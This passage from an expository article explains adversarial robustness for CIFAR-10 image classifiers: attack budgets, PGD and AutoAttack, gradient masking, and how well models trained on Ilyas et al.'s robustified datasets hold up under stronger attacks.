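# Non-robust features and the return of adversarial vulnerability in models trained on robustified datasets

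## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy, and features

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-known cases are photographs, where a pattern too faint for a person to notice can make a neural network mistake a cat for a truck. One influential explanation is that this vulnerability comes from the training data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used a model that resists such changes to rewrite a training set, then trained a new model on it in the ordinary way. The new model was also resistant, but puzzlingly little. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, the original resistant model classified 61.6% of test images correctly under a common attack, while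 the model trained on the rewritten data classified 2.0% correctly.

### Budgets and norms

Most experiments on this question use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so a model's input is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. Suppose a classifier computes a score for each class, picks the class with the highest score, and classifies an image x correctly. Another image z is an adversarial example at x if the classifier gets z wrong, all of z's pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and the distance from x to z is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The budget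 is kept small so that z should still look like the same class as x, since nobody checks thousands of attacked images by eye.

Researchers measure the distance by either the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number, or the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The standard budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. The ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker raise or lower each of the image's 3,072 numbers by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 budget limits the total length of the change, which the attacker may concentrate in a handful of pixels or spread over the whole picture.

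The conversion between the two norms matters because Ilyas and colleagues worked mainly with ℓ2 and Crawford and colleagues with ℓ∞. If each of an image's d numbers changes by ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is ε√d. For CIFAR-10, √3,072 is about 55.4, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to about 1.74. Even a budget of 3/255 allows about 0.65, which exceeds an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over the image moves each number by only 2.3/255. Length alone doesn't determine which attack is harder to resist, because an ℓ2 attacker, unlike an ℓ∞ attacker, can concentrate the change on the few pixels where a model is most sensitive. Still, a model may do well at ℓ2 0.5 and very badly at ℓ∞ 8/255 without the two measurements contradicting each other.

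### Measuring robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each image within a stated budget. Ideally, researchers would test the worst alteration the budget allows, but they usually can't compute it for a large network, so they run an attack and count the images the model still gets right. A better attack might cause more errors, so robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst alterations.

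The attacker's task is to raise the model's loss L, the number that training tries to push down, which is large when the model gives little probability to the right class y. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step. It computes how the loss changes with each input number and moves each number by the full budget in the harmful direction:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and ∇ₓ for the gradient with respect to the image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

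xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The projection Π moves the image back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step exceeds the budget. The name "projected gradient descent" is slightly misleading, because the attack increases the loss. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, instead of its signs.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is a reason to trust PGD, since it suggests that an attacker who relies on gradients will rarely find a much higher loss. Measured accuracy still depends on the choice of attack. At 8/255, their resistant CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 56.1% of test images under the one-step method, 50.0%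 under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. The public leaderboard RobustBench now lists the paper's model at 44.04%.

PGD's error is only two points here, but it is far larger on other models. Croce and Hein attribute such errors partly to PGD's fixed step size and partly to its usual loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right class. When a model is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of its answers, so the model looks robust when it is not. This is a case of gradient masking, which is apparent robustness that comes from misleading or missing gradients.

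AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's remedy, runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune them for each new model:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with a step size that adjusts itself. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves them, and returns to the best point so far, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stalled.
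- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search and aims at nine wrong classes in turn. Its loss is a ratio of differences between scores, so rescaling the scores has no effect on it.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that carries the image into another class.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the model per image.

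AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of its four attacks succeeds. The attacks differ so that one can succeed where another fails. For one published defence in Croce and Hein's tests, APGD-CE left 89.48% of the images correctly classified and targeted APGD-DLR left none; the defence's own paper had reported a robust accuracy of 31.4%. For another, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. Across 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure in all but one case, and more than ten points lower in 13.

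AutoAttack is still the accepted protocol, as Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, describes it, but it too yields only an upper bound. RobustBench keeps a separate column for the lowest accuracy anyone has reached. One entry falls there from 75.28% to 73.10%. Another falls from 71.28% to 64.20% once the attacker adds perturbations computed on the older model from which its builders started. A high robust accuracy therefore deserves some suspicion. A figure like 2.0% deserves much less, since a stronger attack could only lower it. (It can lie below the 10% that blind guessing would score on ten classes because the attacker picks perturbations that produce wrong answers.)

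### Adversarial training and transfer

Standard training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss on the data as given:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

where E is the average over images and labels. Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the average:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization is the attack, which looks for the worst change δ within the budget for the current model, and the outer minimization is the training. Mądry and colleagues approximate the two in alternation. For each batch of images, they run PGD against the current network, then update its parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. On CIFAR-10 they used seven PGD steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, so each update takes several times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training with faster attacks can fail badly. A network trained at that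 budget against the one-step method learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations the method produces but remained vulnerable to PGD.

Adversarial training greatly increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared standard and adversarial training on the same kind of CIFAR-10 network. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, standard training gave 92.20% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gave 79.57% and 41.93%. With a budget of 2/255 for both training and attack, adversarial training gave 89.64% clean accuracy and 69.92% robust accuracy.

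Models have since become considerably more robust. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at ℓ∞ 8/255 reaches 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, while the leaderboard's standard model has 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy. The top model's training data included 300 million synthetic images, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. Bunzel compared the leaderboard's robust models with standard ones of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10, the robust models had lower clean accuracy by an average of 7.6 points at ℓ∞ 8/255 and 3.5 points at ℓ2 0.5, which Bunzel calls the weaker threat.

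Adversarial examples also transfer between models. A perturbation computed against one model often fools another, especially when the two are similar. Seven-step PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' robust network from 87.3% on clean images to 50.0% when the attacker used the network's own gradients. Accuracy was 64.2% when the perturbations came from a second copy trained separately in the same way, and 86.0% when they came from a copy with standard training.

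Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer by arguing that two networks trained on the same kind of data are likely to learn the same fragile patterns, so a change that disturbs those patterns misleads both. Crawford and colleagues use this idea as a test. If a perturbation also fools copies of a network that differ only in their random starting weights, they take this as a sign that it altered some pattern in the data rather than merely exploiting a quirk of one set of weights.

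### What counts as a feature

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a real number. The brightness of one pixel would qualify, as would the strength of a faint, unnamed texture, or the furriness of an image if someone could write it as a function. To keep the definitions simple, they consider two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. They also shift and scale every feature so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data. Otherwise, multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as informative.

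A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

so that on average it leans towards the right label. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still leans that way after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted change to each input:

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

The set Δ(x) contains the permitted changes, such as all those with ℓ2 norm at most 0.5, and "inf" means taking the most damaging one. A useful non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more, so an attacker can make it point, on average, to the wrong label. Crawford and colleagues extend these definitions to more than two classes by giving each feature one value per class and using the value for the true class.

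Robustness is relative to Δ. The same feature can be robust at 3/255 and non-robust at 8/255, so a claim that a dataset contains only robust features is incomplete without a perturbation budget.

Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier as the sign of a weighted sum of features, sgn(b + Σ w_f · f(x)), where w_f is the weight of feature f and b is a constant. The final step of a deep network has this form, because the output layer only takes weighted sums of the activations, which are the numbers produced by the last hidden layer, or representation layer. Ilyas and colleagues therefore treat those activations as the features the network uses. This is convenient because anyone with the network can compute them, though each activation depends on many earlier layers and may combine several simpler signals.

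Any feature that correlates with the label helps reduce the standard loss, whether or not the feature is robust. The adversarial loss, however, penalizes weight on features whose correlation with the label an attacker can reverse.

### A worked example

Tsipras and colleagues devised an artificial task that puts robust and non-robust features in different coordinates. This version of it uses rounder numbers. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate, x₁, equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise. Another hundred coordinates are only weakly correlated with y, and each is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.2y and variance 1. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, so it can change every coordinate by up to 0.4.

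A single weak coordinate has the right sign 57.9% of the time, slightly better than chance. The average of a hundred independent weak coordinates has the right sign 97.7% of the time. Its mean is still 0.2y, but averaging shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, so the sign is wrong only when the noise goes more than two standard deviations in the wrong direction. If an attacker subtracts 0.4y from each weak coordinate, the mean becomes −0.2y, the same as for the opposite class, and the average has the right sign only 2.3% of the time. The same change to the first coordinate turns a 1 into 0.6, which leaves the sign the same, so its accuracy stays at 90%.

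Under these definitions, x₁ is 0.8-useful (0.9 minus 0.1), and it is 0.4-robustly useful because the attacker can lower it by 0.4. The average of the weak coordinates, rescaled to variance one, is 0.89-useful, but the attack lowers this to −0.89. The average is therefore the more useful of the two features but is non-robust. If the attacker's budget were 0.1, the average would count as robust and would still be right on 84.1% of examples under attack.

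A standard learner with unlimited data would use every coordinate. The most accurate rule gives x₁ a weight of about 2.2 and each of the hundred weak coordinates a weight of 0.4, so the weak coordinates together easily outweigh x₁. This rule reaches 98.8% accuracy on clean data and 4.3% under attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every classifier on this data. If x₁ matches the label with probability p, a classifier with clean error δ has robust accuracy of at most δ·p/(1 − p) against an attacker who can shift the weak coordinates by twice their mean. Here p = 0.9, so the bound is 9δ, and a classifier with 98.8% clean accuracy has at most 11% robust accuracy. To exceed 90% clean accuracy, a classifier must sometimes predict against x₁ because the weak coordinates disagree with it, and the attacker can create that disagreement by shifting those coordinates.

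Adversarial training avoids this problem by ignoring the weak coordinates. Each unit of weight on one of them adds 0.2 on average towards the right answer but lets an attacker subtract 0.4. Because the training loss accounts for the attack, the best weight is zero. The learner then relies on x₁ and scores 90% with or without an attack.

Standard training can also produce the same classifier if the training data is changed so that the weak coordinates have mean zero regardless of the label, while x₁ stays as it was. The weak coordinates then carry no information about y, so a standard learner with enough data gives them no weight and predicts the sign of x₁. Its accuracy on the original distribution is 90%, with or without an attack.

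| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack of 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the weak coordinates | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Standard learning, original data | 98.8% | 4.3% |
| Adversarial training, original data | 90% | 90% |
| Standard learning, weak signal removed | 90% | 90% |

This is the hope behind robustified datasets, which are training sets rewritten so that only robust features predict the label. If it holds for photographs, adversarial training, which takes a lot of computation, is needed only once, to produce a model that guides which features to keep. Anyone can then use ordinary training on the rewritten data to get a robust model. Success would also suggest that the vulnerability comes at least partly from the data, since the learner in the last row of the table is the same one that failed in the second row, and only the data differ.

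Tsipras and colleagues found early support on real images, in a very simple setting. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens, with each pixel as a feature, and used only the pixels whose correlation with the label exceeded a threshold. With a small number of strongly correlated pixels, standard training gave better robustness than adversarial training. As they added weaker pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) reaches a matching theoretical result: in models where the features separate, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes entirely from the non-robust features and would vanish if they were removed. It leaves open what could replace them without a loss of accuracy. In the example nothing replaces them, and accuracy drops from 98.8%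 to 90%.

The example is in several ways favorable to the hope that training on rewritten data produces a robust model. One is that it assumes ample data. In a finite sample, the weak coordinates will correlate slightly with the label by chance, even after their real signal is gone, so a learner will give them small weights. With ordinary least squares and 10,000 rewritten training examples, these weights are harmless and robust accuracy stays at 90%. With 500 examples, they average about 0.024 in size, and an attacker who pushes all hundred coordinates by 0.4 gets a total effect of about 0.96, twice what is left of the contribution from x₁. Robust accuracy drops to roughly 5%, but clean accuracy is still just under 90%, so it does not reveal the vulnerability.

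The definitions are also looser than the example suggests. One can add x₁ to three times a coordinate of pure noise, a standard normal draw unrelated to the label, and rescale the sum to variance one. The resulting feature is 0.25-useful, and an attack of 0.4 takes that value to −0.25, so it formally counts as a useful non-robust feature. Yet all its information about the label comes from x₁, which is robust, and all the extra fragility comes from the noise. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions allow such constructions, but argue that their experiments show something stronger, because models could not have learned to classify ordinary test images from such features.

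Most importantly, the example's features are already separated into robust and non-robust ones. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) shows how much this separation depends on the choice of coordinates, using a related model in which a single direction carries the label. In coordinates aligned with that direction, the signal is separate from the nuisance variation. If the axes are rotated, each coordinate mixes a little signal with a lot of nuisance variation, so the same data can look like a collection of predictive but non-robust features. Nobody chose pixels to separate robust from non-robust signals, so the non-robust signal in CIFAR-10 has to be found before it can be erased. Ilyas and colleagues used the representation layer of an adversarially trained network for this.

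## How a robustified dataset is built

Ilyas and colleagues start with a classifier C that is already robust because they trained it adversarially. They want a new data distribution, D_R, on which the features C uses predict the label as well as they did before, while every other feature predicts nothing. If F_C is the set of features C uses and D is the original distribution, the aim is:

E over D_R of [ f(x) · y ] = E over D of [ f(x) · y ], if f is in F_C

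E over D_R of [ f(x) · y ] = 0, for every other f

On data like this, standard training could learn only from C's features. The formula has no term for robustness, so robustness depends on the choice of C. The same method with a non-robust C produces a very different dataset, and Ilyas and colleagues use one as a control.

To approximate this aim on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues use the activations of C's representation layer as F_C and adjust them by changing the image.

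### The procedure

For CIFAR-10 the steps are as follows.

1. Train the source model adversarially. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, and trained it against seven-step PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Let g be the function that turns an image into the activations of this network's representation layer.
2. Take a training image x with label y, say a frog, and compute g(x).
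3. Draw another training image x₀ at random, without looking at y. It might be a truck.
4. Change x₀ by gradient descent to shrink the distance ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂, where x_r is the current state of the changing image. Each step moves the image by an ℓ2 length of 0.1, and any pixel value that leaves the range from 0 to 1 goes back to the nearest end of it. Take 1,000 steps.
5. Store the final x_r with the label "frog".

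Repeating this for all 50,000 training images gives a training set of the same size. A new network then learns from that set by standard training and is tested on unmodified photographs.

Step 4 updates the image the same way a PGD attack does, but without a perturbation budget. A budget of 0.5 would allow five steps of 0.1 in a straight line. A thousand such steps can cover a path of length 100, and no two CIFAR-10 images are more than 55.4 apart, so the truck can become a completely different image.

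The rewriting also takes a lot of computation. Seven-step adversarial training computes about eight gradients per image on each pass through the data, seven for the attack and one for the update. Rewriting the dataset at a thousand steps per image therefore takes roughly as much computation as 125 passes of adversarial training. D_R saves computation only if people train many models on it.

### Two assumptions

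Matching the activations satisfies the first line of the aim. If x_r and x produce nearly the same activations, each activation is about as correlated with y as it was in the original dataset.

The second line is harder to satisfy, because Ilyas and colleagues have no access to the features outside F_C and can't set their correlations to zero. They rely on two assumptions instead. The first is that the starting image carries no information about y. This holds because x₀ is drawn at random, so any traces of a truck that remain in it appear under the label "frog" about as often as under any other label. With 50,000 images, the chance correlation for a typical feature is only around 0.004.

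A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and a ResNet-50's representation layer has 2,048 activations, so many different images could produce almost the same activations. The starting image largely determines which of them gradient descent reaches.

The other assumption is that the descent leaves features outside F_C unchanged. This holds exactly in the artificial task of the previous section. A robust source model there uses only the first coordinate, so g(x) = x₁, and the descent changes x₁ until it matches the target. The gradient of the distance is zero in the hundred weak coordinates, so they keep their values from the starting example, whose label is unrelated to y.

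For photographs, the method does not guarantee that features outside F_C will be uncorrelated with the label. Gradient descent changes pixels that many features depend on, and the direction of the change depends on x and so on its label. The objective does not penalize changes that also add label information to features outside F_C. Zero correlation may also be unattainable if robust features are themselves made of non-robust ones.

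Ilyas and colleagues also built a version of D_R that starts from Gaussian noise instead of another photograph. It needs 10,000 steps per image.

### The 2019 results

The table shows accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. Crawford and colleagues use M for a model with standard training on the original data, M_adv for its adversarially trained counterpart, and M_R for a model with standard training on D_R. D_NR, the "non-robust dataset", is the control.

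| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| M_adv | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| M_R, D_R built from images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| M_R, D_R built from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Standard training on D_NR built from images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard training on D_NR built from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

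Changing only the training images raises robust accuracy from 4.49% to 48.20%, a striking gain, but M_R still falls well short of M_adv. At a budget of 0.25, M_R gets a little over half of the improvement that adversarial training brings. At 0.5, the budget used to train the source model, it gets less than a third, and the gap in robust accuracy between M_R and M_adv grows from 34 points to 49. M_R's clean accuracy is also about five points lower than M_adv's.

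The main figure in the paper plots the results at 0.25, and an appendix gives those at 0.5. In a Reddit discussion of the paper, a reader took the figure as a sign that robust features contribute most to accuracy. The first author, posting as andrew_ilyas, replied that it shows only what a classifier does when it has only robust features to use. He added that one could easily pick a larger budget, still imperceptible, at which robust classifiers do much worse. Later re-evaluations of M_R support this.

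Ilyas and colleagues checked whether gradient masking could explain the 48% by running PGD for up to 2,500 steps, then switching to the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares class scores directly, for 1,000 steps. They searched over step sizes for each attack. Accuracy never fell by more than two points and levelled off at 48.27% under both. These were serious checks for 2019, but both attacks follow gradients, and AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free component, came out a year later.

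The noise-built dataset does 7.5 points better at 0.5 but no better at 0.25. Ilyas and colleagues changed both the starting images and the number of steps, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Leftovers from the starting photographs may do some harm because they could resemble a class, which noise does not. The noise version also ran for ten times as many steps, so it may match the target activations more closely.

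*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports an early outside check. Preetum Nakkiran, who was initially sceptical, trained models on the released D_R and found that they "seemed non-trivially robust". He checked only the training half of the experiment, since he used the images Ilyas and colleagues had published and didn't build a new set from a new source model.

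Ilyas and colleagues repeated the construction on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs that they sorted into nine broad classes such as dogs, turtles and insects. It took 2,000 steps of length 1 per image, and the attack budget was 3. A conference reviewer of the paper noticed that M_R looked more robust there than on CIFAR-10 and asked whether there was a good explanation, but the published version doesn't include one.

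### The control with a standard source model

Ilyas and colleagues built D_NR with the same procedure but used M as the source model instead of M_adv. Networks trained on D_NR reached 87.68% clean accuracy and almost no robustness. The CIFAR-10 training settings for D_R and D_NR were identical. So rewriting images through a thousand steps of descent from random starting images does not by itself make a model robust. The robustness of M_R depends on which model's activations the images match. Crawford and colleagues repeated this control and got a similar result, with 81.5% clean accuracy and 3.4% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 3/255.

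Another reviewer asked whether the rewritten images resembled their starting images or their targets, and suggested that if they resembled the starting images, the "robust" features could hardly be robust. The images in D_R look like their targets, while those in D_NR look more like their starting images, so a person would see, for example, a truck labeled "frog".

This difference is expected given the two source models. Small changes to an image can change a standard network's activations a lot, so gradient descent can match a frog's activations without changing the truck image much. Adversarial training makes a network's activations less sensitive to small changes, so gradient descent has to alter the image visibly to match those of a frog.

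The control learned mostly from images that look mislabelled, yet it classifies real photographs correctly slightly more often than M_R. When the construction starts from noise, the D_NR images no longer resemble natural photographs, and the control's clean accuracy falls to 45.60%. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the images have become too unlike the test set. The D_R images built from noise do resemble the originals, and M_R loses almost no clean accuracy.

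In the Reddit discussion, andrew_ilyas reported that these models also had non-trivial accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers had collected independently. This result addresses the concern that the models had somehow adapted to the standard CIFAR-10 test set.

### Does the dataset just encode the source model?

The source model, M_adv, computed every image in D_R, so a sceptic may suspect that the images indirectly store its weights. If so, M_R would be robust because training had reconstructed M_adv, and the experiment would provide little evidence about features.

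Building a robustified dataset resembles two existing methods. In model distillation, a new model learns to imitate an existing one, usually by training on the old model's outputs instead of the original labels. In dataset distillation, researchers construct a small set of synthetic inputs whose gradients push a network towards chosen weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their experiment is a form of distillation, but say it differs from both methods. They keep the original labels and the ordinary training loss, and change only the images. They also don't aim for particular weights. Inputs that encode weights tend not to look like natural images, whereas D_R has a recognizable picture for every original.

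The paper's direct test was to train networks on D_R and D_NR with architectures different from the source model's, because weights for a ResNet-50, for example, are useless to a network with different layers. The paper reports the same results for both datasets but gives no figures, so it isn't possible to say how much robustness was lost by changing the architecture.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) raises a subtler version of the objection. It addresses a companion experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues perturbed images slightly so that a standard model assigned them to another class, relabelled them with that class, and trained a new model on the result. The new model did well on ordinary test images. Wallace argued that information about the first model had leaked into the dataset through the labels, and that the perturbations weren't necessary.

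Wallace trained a ResNet-18 for two passes through CIFAR-10, which gave 63.1% test accuracy. He then used this network to label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these unperturbed images, with their wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. In another test, a network trained to recognize handwritten digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled an 8. A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels classified 91.04% of real handwritten digits correctly.

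The labels in D_R are correct, so the leak Wallace describes can't happen in the same way. But the objection still applies, because the source model has shaped the pixels, and it did so through 2,048 activations per image rather than one label.

In their reply in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) distinguish two meanings of "distillation". One is copying weights, which is impossible across architectures. The other is getting a new model to use the same features as the old one, which is possible and which they say is "precisely our hypothesis". They add that agreement with a model on many examples doesn't by itself determine a deep network. A linear classifier with d inputs can be recovered from about d + 1 suitable labelled points, but a deep network can fit the whole training set in many different ways. Something in the images must therefore lead the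 new model to use features that work on new photographs.

This seems right as far as it goes, and the two sides disagree less than they first appear to, since both accept that D_R passes on what the source model learned. *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* (2022) describes the method as transferring an adversarially trained model's knowledge of robust features into another dataset. The control experiments show that images and labels alone can carry this knowledge, but they can't show that anyone could have found D_R without adversarial training, which limits what the result proves about data.

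### Where the missing robustness goes

If D_R contained only the features of M_adv, one might expect M_R to be about as robust as M_adv. Ilyas and colleagues tried to account for the difference by attacking M_R on three sets of images, all with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. On the robustified training images, the ones M_R had learned from, robust accuracy was 77.33%. They then rewrote the test images by the same procedure, and on this robustified test set it was 62.49%. On the ordinary test set it was 48.27%. (That last figure matches the noise-built dataset in the main results, so the breakdown probably concerns that version.)

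They attribute the first drop, of 14.8 points, to a generalization gap, because M_R is less robust on images it hasn't seen, even when they come from the same distribution. They attribute the second drop, of 14.2 points, to distribution shift, because ordinary photographs differ from the robustified ones M_R trained on. One of the conference reviewers had noticed that the robustified images looked like more prototypical examples of their classes, and asked whether they were less diverse than the originals. If they are, M_R trained on few unusual examples of each class.

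Together the two drops come to 29 of the 34 points between M_R and M_adv at this budget, but that total overstates how much of the gap they explain. M_adv's 82.48% was measured on unseen test images, so it already includes whatever accuracy M_adv loses in going from training images to new ones. A fair comparison would need M_adv's robust accuracy on its own training set. If M_adv also loses about ten points between training and test images, both models share most of the first drop of 14.8 points, and that drop explains little of the difference between them.

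The second drop is also ambiguous, because Ilyas and colleagues don't report clean accuracy on the robustified sets. Some of the 14.2 points may come from ordinary photographs that M_R misclassifies even without an attack because they look unfamiliar. The rest would come from photographs that it classifies correctly but that are easier to attack than their rewritten versions, and only these would count as a loss of robustness in the usual sense.

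The hardest result to explain is that an attacker with half the perturbation budget used to train the source model defeats M_R on 22.7% of M_R's own training images. Neither unfamiliar images nor distribution shift can explain these failures, because M_R was trained on these same images. A network usually fits nearly all of its CIFAR-10 training images after standard training, so the attack probably causes most of the failures. If D_R offered M_R only robust features, M_R should be hardest to fool on the images it was trained on.

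There is no similar breakdown at a budget of 0.5, where the gap is larger. Even a complete breakdown would only show on which images robustness is lost, not what the attacker exploits there. M_R could be relying on non-robust features that survived the rewriting, or it could have weaknesses of its own unrelated to predictive features. *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* gives the first explanation, that M_R resists only small perturbations because the rewritten images still contain some non-robust features.

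## How robust the resulting models are

Ilyas and colleagues tested M_R only with gradient-based attacks at fairly small ℓ2 budgets. Three groups have since trained models on robustified CIFAR-10 images and attacked them in other ways, reporting robust accuracies from 0% to over 50%. These results differ mostly because the groups used different budgets, attacks and training methods. With the usual training methods, M_R classifies about 20% of test images correctly under AutoAttack at ℓ2 0.5, but almost none at ℓ∞ 8/255.

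### Real and apparent robustness

Measured robust accuracy can be too high, because an attack can fail on an image even when a permitted change would fool the model. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes the measurement as particularly sensitive to how researchers configure the attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a checklist meant to limit the problem. Evaluators should adapt attacks to the model, use several different kinds, and check that each has converged.

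The failure that matters most here is the gradient masking that overconfidence causes. Let z_i be a model's score for class i and p_i the probability it gives that class. Croce and Hein write the gradient of the cross-entropy loss as

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) · ∇ₓz_y + Σ p_i · ∇ₓz_i

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. An attacker who follows this gradient lowers the score of the right class y through the first term and raises the other scores through the second. As p_y approaches 1, every coefficient approaches zero. That alone does no harm, because ℓ∞ PGD uses only the signs of the gradient and ignores its size. The trouble starts when the computer rounds.

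Suppose the right class leads each of the nine others by 20 points of score. Each wrong class then has a probability of about two billionths. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven digits, so the computer stores p_y as exactly 1, and the first term disappears. The attack still pushes the wrong classes' scores up but no longer pushes the right one's down. If the lead exceeds about 100 points, the computer rounds the remaining probabilities to zero as well, and PGD can't move at all.

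In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trace PGD's overestimates of robustness to rounding errors of this kind, which depend on the gap between the two highest scores. They correct for this by dividing all the scores by that gap and multiplying them by a chosen constant before computing the loss. This leaves the model's answers unchanged but makes the gradient large enough to compute accurately.

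A model with masked gradients may still have some robustness. Croce and Hein examined one published CIFAR-10 defence whose scores were so large that almost every entry of the gradient was zero. PGD was ineffective until they divided the scores by a constant. APGD-CE, the part of AutoAttack that uses cross-entropy, left 79.67% of images correctly classified, while the full AutoAttack left 40.22%. About half of the apparent robustness therefore survived everything they tried.

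Gradient masking can also occur in models without a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in two ordinary networks trained on voting data, which often gave one of the two possible answers a probability of exactly 1. In a third network, the results of APGD did not change steadily with the budget. This is another symptom of masking, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so accuracy under a reliable attack should never rise as the budget grows.

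### Small networks without augmentation

In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) developed adv-KIP, a method that optimises training images directly for robustness. Networks trained on these images did well under PGD, but their accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack. To check whether adv-KIP was at fault, the researchers ran the same tests on networks trained on D_R, robustified data in the style of Ilyas and colleagues.

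They built D_R from a ResNet-50 trained adversarially in the ℓ∞ norm, then trained four smaller networks on D_R: a simple convolutional network (CNN) with three convolutional layers, the older AlexNet and VGG11, and ResNet20, a small relative of the ResNet-50. They did not use data augmentation, the common practice of randomly flipping, shifting or otherwise altering the training images on each pass.

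The simple CNN had 59.15% clean accuracy. Under ℓ∞ attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 52.91% against twenty-step PGD and 0.00% against AutoAttack. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet20 had accuracies of 25.64%, 34.64% and 7.35%, respectively, against PGD, and at most 0.40% against AutoAttack.

The PGD result for the simple CNN trained on D_R was suspicious even before AutoAttack. PGD failed on almost nine in ten of the images that the network classified correctly. When Tsilivis and colleagues trained the same kind of CNN adversarially on the original data, it scored only 31.49% under PGD, so D_R seemed to work far better than the method it was meant to imitate. Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained CNN kept 26.18% accuracy and did better than the one trained on D_R.

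Tsilivis and colleagues ran AutoAttack's four component attacks separately at 8/255, including on networks trained on the images that Ilyas and colleagues had released, which come from an ℓ2-trained source model. The simple CNN appeared robust only under APGD-CE, where its accuracy was 60.02%. Its accuracy was 0.07% under Square Attack, 0.00% under targeted FAB, and 0.00% under targeted APGD-DLR, whose loss doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

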